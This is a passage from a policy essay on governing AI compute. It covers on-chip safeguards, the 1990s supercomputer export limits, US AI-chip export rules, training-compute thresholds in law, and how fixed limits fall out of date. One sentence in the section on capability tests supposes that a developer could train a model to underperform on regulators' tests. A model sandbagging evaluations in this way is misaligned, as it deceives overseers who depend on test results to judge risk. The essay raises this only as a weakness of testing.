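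CNAS adds that governments could require the security features now and leave them switched off until a danger appears. Having them already in the chips would save years in an emergency, as would Carlsmith's brakes.

### Large clusters and single machines

The table matches the mechanisms to the kinds of misuse they might affect.

| Misuse | Mechanisms that could help | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training on thousands of chips | Use reports, fixed sets and licences | Older chips, and training spread over many sites |
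| Diversion of chips to a forbidden country | Location verification and licences | Chips in storage, or licences that last too long |
| Cyberattacks from thirteen smuggled chips | Licences; location checks if the chips go missing | A gang that buys or rents its chips legally |
| Use of a stolen private model | Flexible guarantees that keep the model encrypted | Models that anyone can download |
| Mass surveillance by a government | Licences, if someone else controls them | Governments that make or license their own chips |
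| Attack drones | Licences, in principle | Small, cheap chips that work without a connection |
| Biological advice to beginners | Almost none | The user needs very little computing |
| Fraud and faked images from one home computer | Almost none | Harmful and ordinary work look alike to the chip |

On-chip mechanisms work best when the misuse needs many chips in one place or when the chips were smuggled. They work poorly against small workloads that look ordinary. Processing 73 million tokens for an attack takes the same arithmetic as giving 73,000 customers answers of 1,000 tokens each, so a use report would show the same number of operations in both cases.

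In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) hopes that hardware safeguards could let open-weight models circulate more safely. He suggests capping computation on chips that do not report what they are running, to counter large-scale cyber and biological misuse. A cap might stop someone from attacking thousands of networks at once, but it would not stop a beginner from asking for biological advice. Gomes acknowledges that rules based on computing power offer little control over small open models on consumer hardware.

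Petrie and colleagues likewise acknowledge that flexHEGs could govern only the frontier of AI. CNAS intends its proposals mainly for data-centre chips. It allows for only limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs, if governments control their export in future. The most plausible mechanism would be a cap on how many gaming cards can work together. This could keep a company from building a large cluster of them without affecting gamers, but it would not restrict what someone could do with a single card.

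In 2021 Nvidia designed the RTX 3060, a gaming card, to recognise the calculations for mining the cryptocurrency Ether and run them at about half speed, so that miners would leave the cards to gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by 2022 mining programs had got around similar limits on later cards. Mining was fairly easy to single out because, unlike writing a fraudulent email, it repeats one distinctive calculation.

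Even a perfect lock on new gaming cards would leave the old ones unlocked, and a fraudster needs only one.

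## Whether a limit written today will still fit later

A lock on a chip can only enforce the limit that officials choose, and that limit may become outdated while the lock still works. In the 1990s, for example, the United States limited exports of supercomputers by speed and had to raise the limit seven times in about eight years.

### A test for supercomputer limits

Officials rated each computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Under a 1991 agreement with Japan, the other main producer, a machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more counted as a supercomputer. Exporters needed a licence for most destinations, and some buyers had to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance of the machine.

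The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned a study of whether such limits still made sense. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) concluded that a limit makes sense only if three conditions hold.

1. Some problem important to national security requires a powerful computer.
2. Some country of concern has the scientists and the armed forces to make use of the solution.
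3. Governments can control who gets computers that powerful.

Without the first two there is no reason for a limit, and without the third it cannot work.

Goodman and colleagues turned these conditions into two speeds, and a limit is defensible only between them. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that is already too widely available to control, either because manufacturers sell it in large numbers through many dealers or because owners can easily upgrade a slower computer to match it. The upper bound is the lowest speed, above the lower bound, that a dangerous use still requires.

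*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study of US export controls on high-performance computers, estimated the lowest limit that could be enforced, given the computers already too widely available to control. In mid-1995 this lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). One group of military research tasks needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield uses, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. The study projected that the lower bound would reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, a limit of 7,000 was defensible for about two years.

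The range of defensible limits tends to close because the computing power needed for a given task never increases, and usually falls as software improves, while ordinary machines get faster. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) repeats a report that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, while most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. New dangerous uses can appear at the top of the range and keep a limit defensible, so Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to repeat the analysis at least once a year.

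### How the limit rose

The first two rows of the table give the official definition of a supercomputer. The other rows give the speed above which civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

| Year | Limit in MTOPS | Increase over the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7-fold |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8-fold |
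| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |

The total increase is 974-fold, or a doubling about every thirteen months. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, repeatedly found that officials had not justified the changes.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objected that the Stanford study offered no empirical evidence that computers at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. GAO's enquiries suggested that China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions. Officials could not explain why they had set a stricter limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when the study they relied on considered that level uncontrollable. After the 1996 change, export licences for computers fell from 395 in a year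 to 42, and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American machines.

By 2000 the auditors' main complaint was that the limit applied to single computers but not to clusters of them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had linked ordinary computers into clusters rated at up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. Scientists at one American weapons laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Clusters were an imperfect substitute for a single powerful machine, because running them took more skill than building them.

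The last increase, to 190,000, came too early. The government justified it by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers that fast. GAO checked with all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was making such a server. The Commerce Department had taken the prediction from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase.

In 1998, Goodman and Wolcott repeated their analysis with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They judged the controls still viable but much weaker, because few uses clearly met all three conditions. In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of exporting countries, replaced MTOPS with a new measure of speed.

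### Export limits on AI chips

The American limits on AI chips have changed faster than the chips. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a rating (trillions of operations per second times bits per operation) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the rating the same, and sold the chip in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100 to make the H800.

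| Chip | Rating | Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | About 900 | 6.0 |

Slower links between chips slow training, but engineers can partly work around them. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

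In October 2023 the government removed the condition about links, so the rating alone could bring a chip under control. It also added a measure called performance density, the rating divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not avoid the limit by ordering many small, advanced chips instead of a few large ones. Chips rated between 2,400 and 4,800 became subject to lighter controls if they were dense enough.

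Nvidia responded with the H20, rated just below 2,400. Its rating is only 15% of the H100's, so a training run that takes 3,000 H100s would take about 20,000 H20s. But the H20 has faster memory. With a 70-gigabyte model and one user, it can generate up to 57 tokens a second, compared with up to 48 for the H100. The rule had made training much harder but this kind of inference slightly easier. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 and, according to Nvidia, for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the bandwidth of its links to other chips.

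The government later relaxed the rules for some faster chips. JD Supra reports that the December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China also covered the MI325X and came with a 25% fee for the government. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule under which officials review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal as before, if a chip has a rating below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) adds that independent laboratories in the United States must test the chips first, and that officials still presume refusal for chips re-exported from other countries.

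The MI325X falls just below both figures. In 2026 officials set the limits to fit chips that already existed, whereas in 2022 and 2023 a company had designed its chips to fit the limits. Neither figure seems to come from an estimate of what a dangerous use requires, which was the point of the Stanford test.

### Legal limits on training

Laws on AI models mostly set thresholds based on the total operations used in training. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give several reasons for this choice in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, and others can check it afterwards. The total also corresponds roughly to a model's performance, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

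| Rule | Training threshold | What happens above it | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes a systemic risk, so the developer has to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report to the government | The Commerce Secretary |
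| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | The developer has to publish information about safety and report serious incidents, with more duties for the largest companies | The state legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million.

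The lower American threshold for biological models would have covered Evo 2, which took around 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is twenty times the biological threshold but only a fiftieth of the general one. AlphaFold, at about 10²⁰ operations, is far below both.

The European Commission can change its figure more easily than California can, but Ansari notes that the AI Act doesn't say when to update it or by how much. Parliament and the member states also have three months to object to a proposed change before it takes effect, and either can extend that to six.

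### How a training limit decays

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes *C* operations today, that the law prohibits runs above *L* operations, and that better algorithms divide the requirement by *g* each year. After *t* years the requirement is *C* / *g*^*t*. It falls to the limit when

*t* = ln(*C* / *L*) / ln *g*

After that, a developer can build the dangerous model legally. Barnett cites estimates of *g* ranging from 3 to 60. The table also includes Epoch AI's more recent figure of 6, and assumes that the capability takes 10²⁵ operations today.

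| Limit on training | Requirement falls threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| 10²³ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 13 months |
| 10²² FLOP | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 20 months |

The first row uses the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for their treaty. At any given rate, making the limit ten times stricter always adds the same amount of time, so a government can't get lasting protection by setting a low limit at the start. To last ten years at the slowest of these rates, the limit would have to be almost 60,000 times lower than today's requirement, close to the amount of computation used to train AlphaFold. A limit that low would stop a great deal of harmless research.

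A government could instead lower the limit every year. Barnett says it must do so if dangerous models become trainable below the limit. If the limit were divided by three each year, it would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² in a little over four years. The draft treaty does not monitor training below 10²².

Scher and colleagues propose to address this by restricting research on better algorithms. If the restrictions cut *g* from 3 to 1.2, their limit would last more than twelve years instead of two. The limit therefore depends more on these restrictions, which are the part of the treaty inspectors would find hardest to check.

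### Limits that should rise

Barnett wants a training limit to fall over time, but Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. The recommendations differ because the rules have different targets. Barnett wants to prevent a fixed capability, which takes less and less computation to reach. The European law is aimed at models that match the most advanced ones, whose training computation has doubled about every six months.

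If the European figure stays at 10²⁵ operations, it will cover more models that are far behind the frontier. A training run of that size costs about $14 million on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and cost $2 an hour. If price-performance doubles every two years, the same run will cost $3.5 million in four years and less than $1 million in eight. Small companies would then have duties that legislators designed for the richest ones. Raising the figure tenfold would help for only about twenty months if frontier runs keep growing fourfold a year.

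The vetoed Californian bill had a cost condition of $100 million. As chips get cheaper, that sum pays for more operations, so the bill would have continued to cover only expensive projects without being amended. This would be a serious fault in a limit meant to cover a fixed dangerous capability, because a model with that capability gets cheaper every year and would soon cost less than $100 million.

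A government that wants to monitor the most advanced AI systems and also prevent a particular capability needs two numerical limits, because one must rise over time while the other falls.

### Hooker's criticism

The computer scientist Sara Hooker doubts that training computation is a good guide to risk. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), published when she led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, she argues that the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models.

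She points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The smallest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 7 × 10²³ operations. The smaller model scored higher on common tests with less than a fifth of the computation.

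A developer can also improve a model after training by letting it use other software, giving it longer to answer, or choosing the best of several answers, and none of this counts toward the training total. It is also unclear what the total should include. If one model writes the training data for another, a regulator could count the computation used for both models or only for the second. Hooker adds that governments have not explained why they chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

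Pistillo and colleagues accept that training computation is an imprecise measure of risk, but argue that a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and should come with a way to update it. A regulator cannot test every uploaded model, so it needs an easy way to decide which to examine first. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer loses some time and money on tests.

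This answers the worry about false alarms well, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about models the filter misses. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, was trained with less computation than the European threshold, and that GPT-5, at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, was trained with less than California's. If these estimates are right, both thresholds can miss models that were close to the frontier when they came out. The European Commission can still designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk based on the model's capabilities, but California's definition depends only on the amount of training computation.

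Hooker's criticism is therefore more damaging to a threshold that bans training than to one that triggers a review. When a developer crosses the European threshold, people start to look at what the model can do. Under the draft treaty, the number alone decides whether most training is legal, so a badly set number would ban safe training or allow dangerous training.

Hooker would prefer a moving threshold, such as the top few per cent of models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. This would keep the limit on the most advanced models as they improve. It would not help with risks that depend on a fixed level of capability, because a model outside the top few per cent can still be good enough to attack a hospital.

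### Choosing what to measure

Governments can limit quantities other than total training compute. Each limit restrains some uses much better than others, and technical progress weakens each in a different way.

| Quantity | What a limit restrains best | What weakens the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations in training | Large training runs | Better algorithms, and models that do more of their computing while answering |
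| Speed of a chip or cluster | Training within a useful time | Clusters of permitted chips, and arithmetic with shorter numbers |
| Memory capacity | Running large models | Compression, and smaller models of equal skill |
| Memory bandwidth | Generating text quickly for one user | Chips that keep the model in their own circuits |
| Speed of links between chips | Training across many chips | Training methods that exchange data less often |

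The export rating multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 4-bit operations four times as fast as 16-bit operations has the same rating for both. If developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, a chip with the same rating will do four times as many useful operations, and the limit will be weaker even though no chip has improved.

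A specialised chip could fall below all the current limits. Taalas claims that its chip, with one model built in, generates 17,000 tokens a second. This takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, at two operations per token for each of the model's 8 billion parameters. With 4-bit numbers, that gives a rating of about 1,100, less than a quarter of the 2023 limit. The chip also needs little of the external memory bandwidth that the January 2026 rule measures. Yet a fraudster running thousands of conversations at once might prefer it to an H100.

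Measuring several quantities makes a rule harder to evade only if a chip needs a licence when it exceeds any one of the limits. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded both its limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing either figure. If exceeding one limit is enough, a designer has to stay within all of them, but the rule also covers a larger number of ordinary products. For example, a limit on memory capacity alone could catch a workstation that a film studio uses for animation.

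### Rules that expect to change

The simplest way to keep a limit current is to review it on fixed dates. In 1990 the Commerce Department promised to review its definition of a supercomputer every year, but Goodman and colleagues found that officials tended to put reviews off until industry pressure built up. The changes in the 1990s all raised the limit, as expected when exporters have a strong interest in a higher limit and few people have an equally direct interest in a lower one. This bias does little harm to a rule aimed at the frontier, but it is a serious problem for a limit on a fixed capability, which needs to fall over time.

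A formula could reduce that bias by changing the limit automatically unless officials publish a reason not to. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and discussed indexing them, though this was not a finding of the main panel. But if the formula cuts the limit to a third each year while the true requirement falls to a sixth, the limit will be eight times too high after three years. Officials would still have to measure how fast the requirement is falling and correct the formula.

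Expiry dates force legislators to decide whether a rule is still worth having. They suit powers that a government could abuse, which is why Carlsmith recommends them for a halt. But a useful rule may lapse because legislators are busy or divided, or the government may find a way to keep a bad one. The Export Administration Act, the legal basis for the supercomputer controls, expired several times from 1990 onwards. Presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency, so the controls then rested on emergency powers instead of ordinary law.

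A limit tied to measured capability doesn't require calculating how fast it will decay. The law would cover any model that can, for example, take over a well-defended test network, however little computation went into it. Goodman and colleagues proposed something similar for supercomputers. Officials would keep a list of dangerous applications and remove each one once ordinary machines became good enough for it. They also found that the government lacked the data to draw up a good list.

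Capability tests can only be run once a model exists, and by then a thief may copy it or the developer may have released it. Tests can also miss abilities. AISI's agents solved some tasks only with a larger token budget, so a regulator testing with a smaller one would have passed models that were more capable than they seemed. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. A regulator could save work by testing only models built with a lot of computation and using the results to decide what to do next, but it would still miss dangerous small models.

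Governments could also prepare a measure now and put it into effect only after a specified event. Suppose a government wants cloud companies to check the identity of anyone renting thirteen advanced chips, once criminals can get an open-weight model able to break into hospital networks. The checks will start too late if the government waits for that model's release. Judging by how far open-weight models have recently lagged behind closed ones, it has perhaps four to ten months if it acts when a closed model first shows the ability. Writing and passing a new rule could easily take longer, but if legislators have already approved the rule and companies have tested the checks, starting them might take only weeks.

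The trigger has to be specific enough that officials cannot argue for months about whether it has happened. A named test with a pass mark and a named agency to run it would be a better trigger than "a model that poses a catastrophic risk", although the test may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A government may also refuse to act once the trigger is met. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was fully written, but the next administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

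A prepared measure should also have a condition for ending it, and the Stanford test can provide one. A limit on small clusters makes sense only while attackers need more than a home computer. If models keep shrinking at recent rates, a terabyte-sized hacking model could fit on a gaming card in eighteen months to three years. Once it does, the identity checks would burden everyone who rents a small cluster but hardly hinder the gang, so the government should drop them.
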